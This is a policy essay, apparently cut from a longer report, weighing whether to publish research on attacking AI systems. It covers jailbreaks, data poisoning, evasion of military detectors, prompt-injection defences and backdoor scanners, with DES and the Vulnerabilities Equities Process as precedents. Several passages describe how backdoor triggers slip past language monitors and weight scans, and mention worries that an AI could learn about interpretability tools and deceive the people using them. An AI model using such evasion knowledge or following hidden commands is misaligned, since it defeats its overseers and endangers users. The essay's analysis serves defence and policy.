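| How fast does it spread? | Slowly, if each device needs an update | Slowly, if the model needs new training | Quickly on the developer's own servers | Quickly, as software |

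Publishing jailbreaks looks least risky, at least when the aim is to subvert closed systems, because a rival can discover most of them by trying prompts and the companies that run the chatbots can respond within days. Poisoning is harder to judge. An attack prepared before a paper appeared may already be in a model's weights. The paper then comes too late to protect that model's training data, though the owner may learn from it what to look for. Interpretability fits the framework poorly because most of its findings describe how a model works, such as where it represents politeness, and give its owner nothing to repair.

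### Five years with and without publication

Suppose that American researchers discover an attack on a type of detector that both the armed forces and their suppliers use. A rival would find the same attack on its own 12 months later and start using it immediately. The defenders need six months to fix the weakness once they learn of it. In the 60 months after the discovery, how long are the defenders exposed, meaning that the rival knows the attack and the detector is still vulnerable?

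If the researchers publish the attack, the rival can use it from month 0 and the fix arrives at month 6, so the defenders are exposed for 6 months. If the researchers keep it secret, the rival starts at month 12. If the defenders then notice at month 24 and have a fix by month 30, they are exposed for 18 months. If no fix is possible, they are exposed for all 60 months with publication and for 48 months with secrecy.

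| Case | Months exposed if published | Months exposed if secret |
|---|---|---|
| Fix in 6 months, defenders notice the rival's attacks after 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Fix in 6 months, defenders never notice | 6 | 48 |
| Fix takes 36 months, defenders notice after 12 | 36 | 48 |
| No fix | 60 | 48 |
| No fix, and the rival would have needed 36 months to find the attack | 60 | 24 |

Publication leads to fewer exposed months than secrecy whenever the time to a fix and the rival's lag total less than the 60 months. If the lag is a year, this holds even for a fix that takes almost four years, because secrecy also delays the start of the defenders' work. Without a fix, secrecy reduces the exposed months by exactly the length of the rival's lag.

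Most repairs of AI models are partial, though. Suppose the fix still arrives after 6 months but stops only half of the attacks, so each month afterwards counts as half a month of full exposure. Publication then results in a total of 6 + 54 × 0.5 = 33 months, and secrecy results in the same total, 18 + 30 × 0.5 = 33. With these numbers, publishing reduces exposure only if the repair stops more than half of the attacks.

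The example overstates the exposure from publication because it assumes the rival can use the attack on the day the paper appears. If the rival needs four months to turn the paper into camouflage that works outdoors, the exposure falls from six months to two. The example also overstates the exposure from secrecy, because it assumes that researchers who don't publish don't tell the defenders either. If they told the detector's owners privately and nobody leaked it, the fix would be in place six months before the rival found the attack, and the exposure would be zero. Software researchers usually give the vendor this kind of head start, but doing so requires knowing who the owners are.

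### Can anyone fix these weaknesses?

The best measurements concern evasion of image classifiers. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a leaderboard that ranks models trained to resist adversarial examples. It tests them all with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that may change each pixel only slightly. A model without defences usually gets almost nothing right under this test.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 defended models in the catalogue, the newest of which date from 2024. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, the most robust model gets 93.6 per cent of the pictures right without an attack and 75.28 per cent with one, so the attacks succeed on about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right. The average model does much worse.

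| Pictures | Average score without an attack | Average score under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 87.5% | 53.4% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | 66.6% | 32.1% | 48% |
| ImageNet (a thousand classes, smaller changes) | 73.1% | 46.7% | 64% |

If the share of answers that survive an attack roughly matches the share of attacks that a repair stops, the average defended model is close to the break-even point of one half, and the best is well above it. So for evasion by tiny changes to a picture, the figures tend to favour publication but don't settle the matter.

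The repair also makes a model less accurate on undisturbed images, which affects its owner whether or not anyone attacks. Bunzel compared each defended model with an ordinary model of the same or a closely related design. On undisturbed images, the defended models scored 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. An army that expects an attack on one image in a thousand may reasonably prefer the ordinary model, because it makes fewer mistakes on the other 999.

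Some of the remaining failures come from invalid test pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined a model that scored 73.71 per cent, failing on 2,629 of 10,000 pictures. In a small study, people's answers suggested that 727 of these failures involved invalid pictures, because the attack had changed what they seemed to show. Without those pictures, the model would score about 79 per cent. Models therefore can't reach 100 per cent on this benchmark, and the gap between the best models and people is narrower than it looks.

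However, a benchmark score is only an upper bound on a model's robustness, since a cleverer attack may lower it. *Auto-ART* (2026) and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) both report that published defences, for image models and language models alike, have repeatedly failed under stronger or better-adapted attacks. The tests also cover a narrow range of attacks. For example, a test that limits changes to eight brightness steps per pixel doesn't cover a pattern painted on a lorry, which can change the image by much more.

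The outlook is poorer for language models. *Position* (2025), a paper by researchers in the field, argues that a decade of work brought slow progress even on "toy" problems such as tiny changes to pictures, and that the problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Anyone can check whether a picture's label is wrong and how much each pixel changed. But testers have to judge whether a summary of 200 web pages has become misleading, so two of them may disagree about whether an attack worked.

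Defences outside the model have better prospects. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that evasion research is at an impasse because it focuses too narrowly on making models robust, and that designers should instead defend models as parts of a larger system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with a test of nine set-ups against an automated attacker that learned from its failures. The only defence that held, a separate program that checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

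That result is encouraging for leaks, but not for slanted summaries. *Beyond Pattern Matching* suggests that the defences that last tend to rely on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a document came from or whether a different model agrees. Defences of that kind might help against slanted summaries.

### The defenders' reply

Researchers who publish attacks can reasonably answer that, without their work, nobody would know that so many defences fail. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) describes how he and three colleagues spent two months breaking thirteen defences, which their developers had presumably tested in good faith. Without public attacks, a contractor could have sold one of these defences to the armed forces with a convincing paper to support it, and the armed forces would have discovered its weaknesses during a war.

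The argument is strongest for defences that nobody has deployed yet, because breaking one harms no users. If the defence already protects a system in use, the same paper gives a rival a place to start. The argument also shows only that somebody has to test defences, which could be done privately, as in SABER. Openness brings in more testers, and more independent ones. Four volunteers who want to expose weak claims may do more in two months than a contractor who hopes for a follow-on contract.

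Public testing has not produced strong defences, however. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) noted that attack research had flourished while defence research had lagged, and gave defence builders detailed advice on testing their own work honestly. Complaints about poor evaluation were still appearing in 2026. So far, defenders have mostly learned from these publications what not to trust, which is still useful to a commander deciding whether analysts should keep looking at the pictures.

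### Are armed forces quick enough?

A published weakness helps only the defenders who act on it. There is little public evidence on how quickly armed forces retrain and replace their models. Congress gave the Pentagon 18 months to finish its framework for testing models, which gives a rough idea of the pace.

If the Pentagon can't start fixing a weakness until such a framework exists, and then needs six months for the repair, publication would expose it for 24 months in the timeline. Secrecy would expose it for 36 months, because the same process would start only at month 24, when somebody noticed the rival's attacks. Slowness hurts defenders under either policy, but secrecy becomes the better policy only if the fix takes about four years or never arrives.

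Some systems may be that slow to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish repairs that one organisation can make centrally from those that need action by many separate users. Maven and the chatbot portal can be repaired centrally, since a single update reaches everyone. But someone has to collect or visit every laptop that runs a model offline, and every stored drone with a model on board. Attack drones fly only once, though, so in a long war the next batch can carry the new model, and the weakness disappears as the old drones are used up.

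Defenders also have to hear about the weakness. A rival's intelligence service can assign people to read every relevant paper, but the person who runs a detector at a brigade headquarters will probably never see one. Catalogues such as MITRE's and test suites such as JATIC help somewhat by turning papers into routine checks.

### The cipher that IBM hardened in secret

In cryptography, a government once kept a general method of attack secret for well over a decade. In the early 1970s a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted as a national standard in 1977. Coppersmith, a member of that team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known since 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a technique that works against many ciphers.

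DES mixes a message with a secret key using XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. For example, the key 1100 turns the messages 1011 and 0110 into 0111 and 1010. XORing the two results gives 1101, and so does XORing the two original messages, because the key cancels out. An attacker who doesn't know the key can therefore still follow how a difference between two messages moves through this step of the cipher.

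Other steps use lookup tables, where a given difference may lead to some results more often than others. With enough pairs of messages, an attacker can use this unevenness to find the key. IBM's team chose the tables so that no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs with a given difference could produce the same result. Coppersmith explains that the team published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), it had concluded that publishing the reasons would reveal the technique and the United States would lose its lead over other countries.

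Researchers elsewhere found parts of the technique in 1988, and papers describing it appeared from 1990, after about fifteen years of secrecy. DES turned out to be strong against the attack, which needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the victim's own machine. In the case of DES alone, secrecy worked very well, because the defenders fixed the cipher before anyone used it and their rivals learned nothing from them.

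Designers who did not know the secret technique fared worse. The Japanese company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL, and the first public papers on the technique used it to attack FEAL. Secrecy also reduced trust in IBM and the NSA, since many people suspected that the unexplained tables hid a "trap door" for the government. Coppersmith's article, published seventeen years after the standard, was partly meant to dispel this suspicion.

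*Standing the Test of Time* (Landau, 2000) shows that a community of public cryptographers grew up around DES. Academics and companies found the algorithm worth attacking because the algorithm itself was public and the NSA had certified it. One of these cryptographers, Mitsuru Matsui, discovered linear cryptanalysis eighteen years after DES became a proposed standard. Landau thinks the technique was new, which suggests that the experts at IBM and the NSA had missed it.

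When NIST set out to replace DES, it let the public attack the candidates. Rival cryptographers found a flaw in Deutsche Telekom's candidate at the first public meeting. The designers of the finalists often chose the number of rounds with published attacks in mind. NIST picked a winner in 2000, and the US government now uses it to protect its own secrets.

This history supports publication, but machine learning resembles cryptography less than researchers tend to think. Cipher designers can add a lot of security with a little more computing. Coppersmith points out that encrypting a message three times makes differential cryptanalysis exponentially harder. Making image models more resistant to attack, by contrast, has so far caused them to make more errors on ordinary pictures.

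A cipher has a precise job, and its users can change the key in seconds if a spy steals it. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the algorithm and that only the key has to stay secret. A detector has no equivalent of a key, so whoever steals its weights can study it until the owner replaces the whole model. Keeping the model secret does protect it to some extent, so the cryptographers' contempt for secret designs would be misplaced here.

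The secrecy that worked in the 1970s is just as hard to repeat. When IBM made its discovery, very few people outside governments worked on ciphers, and one team could protect the main system alone. Thousands of researchers now work on attacking AI, many of them in China, and the vulnerable models belong to hundreds of owners.

### Does interpretability favour the defender?

Defenders normally have their model's weights and rivals don't, so a tool that needs the weights ought to help defenders more. They can use it to audit a model for hidden behaviour before anyone relies on it. Backdoors are the clearest test case because ordinary testing misses them.

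The TrojAI programme's detection method required the tester to have examples of the trigger, but later results suggest a way around this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarises two of them. Researchers trained models to misbehave on a hidden cue, and simple detectors that read the models' internal values detected when the models were about to misbehave, scoring above 99 per cent on a scale where 50 is chance. This worked even when the examples used to build the detectors had nothing to do with the cue.

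The other result is a Microsoft scanner that looks for traces of poisoned training examples and ranks possible triggers using the model's internal attention patterns and other signs. Without being given the trigger or its effect, it detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

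Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean models would still clear all 13 about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). If a ministry used that scanner on 1,000 downloaded models, ten of which had a backdoor, it would find about nine of the ten but also flag about 50 clean models, so only one alarm in six or seven would be real. That is tolerable if a second method can check the flagged models.

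*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights and a planted trigger that made them switch languages. The trigger took shape within the first quarter of the layers and largely used the same components that normally control the output language, so a defender would know where to look. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that in the middle layers the signal travels in a form that language detectors miss. The detectors classify the text as English almost until the model answers in another language. A monitor that checks only for a change of language would therefore miss the trigger in most of the layers.

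Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, went further and searched for the trigger in the weights alone, without running the model. In two small models, the top-ranked candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But an attacker who knew how the scan worked could defeat it without giving anything up. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term transferability for how easily defensive knowledge can be turned into a better attack. In their example, the makers of Grover, a fake-news generator, filtered out the articles that their detector recognised, and the remaining ones were harder to detect.

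Commenters on AI safety forums have concluded that interpretability tools should stay offline, in an isolated library shared by trusted researchers. They worry that an AI system could learn about the tools from the web and then deceive the people who use them. The argument applies at least as well to a foreign intelligence service that plants backdoors, which would study a paper like Khilar's. This objection to publishing is serious because a scanner that catches only careless attackers is of little use against a state.

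Keeping the tools offline would have its own drawbacks. The buyers who need a scanner most are those who build on foreign or downloaded models and have no laboratory of their own. A library that served all of them would not stay secret for long. Nobody outside would test the scanners either, so users might trust one that doesn't work, as buyers might have trusted ineffective defences in the past. Publishing several scanners that rely on different signs makes an attacker's work harder than publishing one, because he has to hide from all of them at once. Khilar found that in some models built to defeat the scan, the trigger still ranked first in certain places in the weights, so a better scan might find it.

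Timing also favours publication. An attacker who planted a backdoor in 2024 can't go back and change it to evade a scanner published in 2026. Anyone who still has the poisoned model can scan it, while the attacker can apply what he learns from the paper only to models he has yet to poison.

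## Which findings, if any, should be kept secret?

The case for secrecy differs among four kinds of finding: general methods, weaknesses in systems in use, researchers' published measurements on models that anyone can try, and working tools that armed forces may build against a rival's system. A defence ministry could publish a backdoor scanner, which is a general method, but keep secret which of its own models had failed the scan, because that would reveal weaknesses in systems it uses.

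| Kind of finding | Example | Case for openness | Case for secrecy | Present practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General method | A new way to compute patterns that fool detectors | Most owners of vulnerable models would hear of it no other way | Rivals may get it earlier, and some weaknesses have no repair | Researchers publish |
| Measurement on a public model | How often a chatbot obeys commands hidden in a web page | Buyers can compare models, and developers have a reason to act | Attackers learn which model to aim at | Mostly published, without agreed rules on advance warning |
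| Weakness of a named fielded system | The angle from which a certain drone misses lorries | Allies who use the drone need to know | A rival can use it at once | Secret for military systems, often published for commercial products |
| Working tool against a rival's system | Camouflage tested on a stolen copy of his vision model | Other users of the same model are exposed too | The rival would repair the model | Apparently always secret |

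Practice on secrecy is most settled for military systems. DARPA kept contractors in its GARD program away from these systems, and the teams that attack them in its SABER program need clearances. The argument that more testers find more flaws is weak here, because outsiders can't access the systems and the people who can repair them already have the results.

Researchers publish findings about commercial products more freely. Wang and colleagues published their tests of cars on the market, and researchers regularly publish jailbreaks of the public version of ChatGPT. But a weakness in the public version may also exist in the version on the Pentagon's portal, and the researcher has no way to check.

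The rules for measurements on public models are the least settled. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that AI lacks an established routine for reporting flaws like the one for software, and relies on improvised reporting. The May 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on security flaws, adds that a universal jailbreak affects every customer of a model, and that companies still have to decide who assesses such a finding and how long the finder should wait before publishing it. Most participants in the workshop behind CSET's *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* wanted to experiment with extending existing security practices to AI.

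### Who wants what

Lohn and Hoffman's CSET policy brief *Securing AI* (2022) comes close to recommending openness by default. They want researchers to warn a model's users as well as its vendor, because the vendor often can't repair the model and users must then decide whether to keep relying on it. They also want disclosures to include a working demonstration of the attack. A security team can usually tell from a program's version number whether it has a known flaw. But organisations that have further trained the same base model have different models, and each may have to try the attack to learn whether it works on its own.

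Lohn and Hoffman consider publishing research on attacks fairly safe because attacks on models tend to be brittle. That is a good argument about patterns painted to fool vision models, which can fail when the light changes. It is weaker for prompt injection, since an attacker can copy text exactly. They also wrote before ChatGPT existed.

Kunertova takes a middle position, advising NATO to "deter by ambiguity." NATO would project resilience while keeping the internal architecture of sensitive AI systems opaque, so that adversaries can't work out what they would lose or gain by attacking. It would warn that interference could have serious consequences without saying exactly what would trigger them. It would also limit how many people can access a model's weights.

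Her advice concerns military systems, not academic papers, but it fits well with a rule that researchers may publish methods while armed forces conceal which models, sensors and update schedules they use. Such a rule would stop some disclosures that nobody now treats as sensitive. For example, EdgeRunner named the public model it used to build its military product, and Chinese procurement notices named DeepSeek and Qwen. Hiding such facts probably protects a system better than hiding whether its model has a defence, which made a difference of about one percentage point at most in Fenaux and colleagues' experiments.

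Ambiguity has a drawback as a deterrent, because it hides NATO's strengths as well as its weaknesses and leaves an adversary to judge its detectors by the published failures of other detectors. Kunertova partly anticipates this by asking NATO to demonstrate resilience, which would require it to reveal something. NATO could announce that it regularly attacks its own systems together with industry, as she also recommends, without releasing the results. She adds that NATO must still be able to tell interference from a technical fault, and that secrecy towards adversaries must not weaken accountability inside the alliance.

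Nobody seems to have argued in print that robustness or interpretability research should be restricted because it helps rivals in counter-AI. Comments on AI safety forums come nearest. Some suggest leaving a few secret weaknesses in otherwise robust models, but mainly as a safeguard against dangerous AI systems, not foreign armies. Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about publishing AI research mostly concern misuse. Some government officials may favour restriction without having published their reasons.

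### The equities process for software flaws

Governments already have to decide whether to reveal weaknesses that they could exploit. When a US agency discovers a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, so the maker can fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying and cyber attacks. The government chooses through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests that different agencies have at stake.

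The Washington Times (2017) reported that the Obama administration set up the process for deciding whether to tell software makers about flaws the US government knows of, and that the Trump White House first published its charter in November 2017. Under the charter, intelligence, defence and civilian agencies jointly weigh how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it and how useful it is for American operations. The agencies normally tell the maker, but if they keep a flaw secret, they review that decision every year.

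The White House published the charter under pressure, after the government lost control of secret hacking tools and others used them in large attacks at home and abroad. Lohn and Hoffman note that the best known, the WannaCry attack of 2017, hit Britain's National Health Service particularly hard because the service still used old Windows XP computers for which no fix was available. A secret tool against AI could leak in the same way, but a pattern made for one version of one detector would do less damage than a tool that worked on millions of computers.

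The process is a poor fit for flaws in AI models. Suppose analysts at the National Security Agency find a pattern that makes a common type of detector miss vehicles. The charter covers flaws that are new and not publicly known. The pattern is new, but researchers have written about the underlying weakness for more than a decade. The charter also excludes discoveries that a product was designed without built-in security, and an ordinary image classifier arguably fits that description.

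The analysts would then have to decide whom to tell. Microsoft warns developers that attacks can transfer between models, so the pattern may work on detectors with many different owners. Lohn and Hoffman stress that a flaw may instead affect only one user's model, because that user has adapted it. Both can be right, since many models may share a kind of weakness while a particular pattern works on only a few of them. But the agencies couldn't judge how many people were at risk without testing the pattern on models they may not have.

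The greatest difficulty is that flaws in AI models are hard to repair. US policy assumes that the maker will patch a flaw after hearing of it. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to harden image classifiers in which the winner's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 per cent, even with extra training on over a billion images, and the attacks still worked more than half the time. A repair can also create another weakness. A defence that makes it harder to hide a tank may make it easier to make the software detect a tank that isn't there. Other repairs are too expensive to be worthwhile. After finding a bug in GPT-3's training data, OpenAI decided that it wasn't serious enough to justify retraining the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

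If agencies can't expect a patch, they may conclude that disclosure achieves nothing. Britain's stated policy is not to disclose flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable by design", on the ground that fixing one flaw doesn't make such software secure. Applied to AI models, that reasoning could justify keeping almost every flaw secret. Lohn and Hoffman draw the opposite conclusion, because users who know about an unrepairable weakness can still work around it. Officials running an equities process for AI would therefore have to consider what users could do with a warning, as well as whether the maker could issue a patch.

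The existing process fits some AI products much better. If an agency finds that a hidden command makes one company's chatbot send out files, it can tell the company, which can change the software on its own servers within days. The same is true of ordinary programming errors in the software around a model.

Recent policy hasn't addressed whether to disclose flaws in AI models or keep them secret. Rapid7, a security company, wants the government to update the equities process, but its proposal concerns software flaws that AI finds. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up secret benchmarking of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. According to *Policy Pulse*, the order doesn't address how the flaws these models discover will reach defenders.

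### The mirror problem

Publishing a defence can also put a state at a disadvantage. If American researchers publish a way to make detectors harder to fool, Chinese engineers can use it too, and American forces may find it harder to hide from Chinese drones. A state that hopes to exploit its rivals' AI therefore has a reason to keep its best defences secret.

In *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept*, a 2021 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, Fedasiuk urged American planners to spend more on research that exploits weaknesses in Chinese AI while making American systems more robust. These aims conflict whenever a published defence would protect both sides, a problem he doesn't discuss.

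Suppose the United States has ten systems that a certain attack can fool, and its rival has five. If American researchers publish a defence, contractors install it in eight of the American systems and the rival installs it in three of its own. If they keep it secret, only a few contractors learn of it, and they install it in four American systems, while the rival installs it in none. If each protected American system counts as plus one and each protected rival system as minus one, publication scores 8 − 3 = 5 and secrecy scores 4. But if the rival used the published defence to protect all five of its systems, publication would score only 3. Secrecy is better if it slows the rival more than it slows defenders at home.

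Fedasiuk and his colleagues at CSET examined 21,000 Chinese military equipment contracts from 2020, nearly 350 of which concerned AI. None of the AI contracts focused on resilient networks or secure datasets, even though Chinese officers often wrote that American forces were vulnerable to data poisoning. This suggests China may have been slow to adopt a published defence. But the contracts were unclassified and are now six years old, and the PLA has since asked suppliers for better recognition of people in camouflage.

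The harms to each country are harder to separate when both use the same models. Remler (2026) notes in *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, that the three most used models on OpenRouter, a platform popular with start-ups, were all Chinese in early 2026. If American testers find that one of these models readily follows hidden commands, keeping quiet preserves a possible weapon against Chinese systems built on the model, but it also leaves American companies that use the model exposed. The National Security Agency faces the same dilemma over flaws in Windows, which both its targets and Americans use.

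Remler proposes that the Department of Commerce publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release, including tests of jailbreaks and of how easily an attacker can hijack an agent. So far the department has published only three such assessments, weeks or months after finishing the tests. It found that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as agents based on American models to follow malicious instructions. American buyers can act on that finding, but so can DeepSeek's engineers and the PLA units that want to use its models.

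The Department of Energy's national laboratories would run the other programme in secret. They would test how Chinese models perform in military planning, autonomous cyber attacks and the design of biological weapons. Remler wants the laboratories to use their own computers, partly because a commercial cloud provider could log the questions, which would reveal sensitive information. The programme would produce summaries and risk ratings for the public assessments.

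Remler wants the secret tests to measure the danger that Chinese models pose, not to find ways of subverting them. But testers who attack a model thoroughly would probably also find weaknesses that American forces could exploit. As a compromise, the summaries would let companies learn that a model is unsafe while the details of an attack stayed in the laboratory. This works only if the summary doesn't make the flaw easy to find, and the model's developer would be in the best position to guess it because it has the weights and the training data.

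A state doesn't always benefit when its rival's AI is fragile. It may want the rival's targeting software to overlook its tanks, but it doesn't want the rival's early-warning software to report missiles that aren't there. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) describe a precedent from nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation, with the Soviet Union. Both sides feared an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. A defence that prevents false alarms in warning systems might also be worth sharing to avoid accidental war, if its designers could separate it from defences that help with targeting.

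### Criteria for deciding

Bucknall and colleagues asked which safety research rivals could safely do together, and identified four risks. The work might advance the most powerful AI anywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, or give a partner an opening to cause harm. They did not assess robustness or interpretability research, and publishing a paper differs from running a joint project. But with some adjustment, these risks make a useful checklist for deciding what to publish.

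The first two concern capabilities, and they apply to defences more than one might expect. Bucknall and colleagues warn that safety research can make a system more suitable for deployment, and robustness research does this. An army that doubts its detectors in combat may use them once they resist deception, and Chinese military writers have complained about enemy deception and models that nobody can explain. Even a way of measuring a weakness may help a rival, because it gives the rival's engineers a score to improve.

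Whether a finding exposes sensitive information depends largely on how detailed it is. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. Researchers could similarly report, for instance, that a type of detector, when attacked, misses 40 per cent of vehicles, without saying which drone uses it or from what height they tested it. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest that organisations working together could share standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own measures private.

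A partner in a joint project could use their access to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. A paper gives its readers no such access, so the decision to publish should depend on whether a reader could use the finding against a system in service today. A general interpretability method usually can't be used this way. A measurement on a public model may be usable until the developer responds, and a weakness in a named drone is usable immediately.

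The checklist is therefore clearest on weaknesses in deployed systems, where practice already favours secrecy, and least clear on general methods. A new defence may help a rival deploy its AI even if publishing it exposes nothing sensitive and creates no opening for an attack. Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left out the benefits of particular kinds of research, so the checklist can't be used to judge whether such a defence helps its publishers more than their rival.

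### What restriction would cost

Restricting general methods would probably drive away many of the people who find flaws. Academic researchers need publications to get jobs, and Carlini and his colleagues could hardly have justified spending two months breaking defences if they couldn't publish the results. Requiring clearances would also exclude most foreign researchers. According to Bucknall and colleagues, foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers have most often been based in China since 2017, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

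Research exchange between the United States and China has benefited both countries. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing published deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper image-recognition models, so engineers everywhere could use it. But Bucknall and colleagues note that such American ventures greatly helped China's technology industry, so a government that wanted to slow that industry might see less cooperation as a gain.

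Secrecy would also hide more flaws from the people who depend on the models. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, says that too many organisations adopting AI are unaware of its weaknesses. Publishing fewer attacks would leave them knowing even less, and an organisation won't pay to guard against a weakness it doesn't know about.

It would also be hard to draw a boundary between research to publish and research to keep secret. Woo and Lee tried to hide civilian cars from a detector, and their work is relevant to both traffic cameras and military drones. A reviewer would have to decide whether to withhold such a paper before knowing whether anyone could use it in a war. Suppose American researchers write 1,000 articles a year on adversarial machine learning, of which ten would help a rival. A reviewer who catches eight of those ten but wrongly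 stops 5 per cent of the others would withhold about 58 articles, 50 of them harmless. Researchers would probably also avoid subjects near the boundary, so more harmless research would be lost than those 50 articles.

A secrecy rule designed for armies would harm civilian systems most, because few engineers at carmakers, hospitals or banks have security clearances. Summaries of the kind Remler proposes would help these engineers choose between products, but a carmaker's engineers would still need the attack itself to check whether a repair works.
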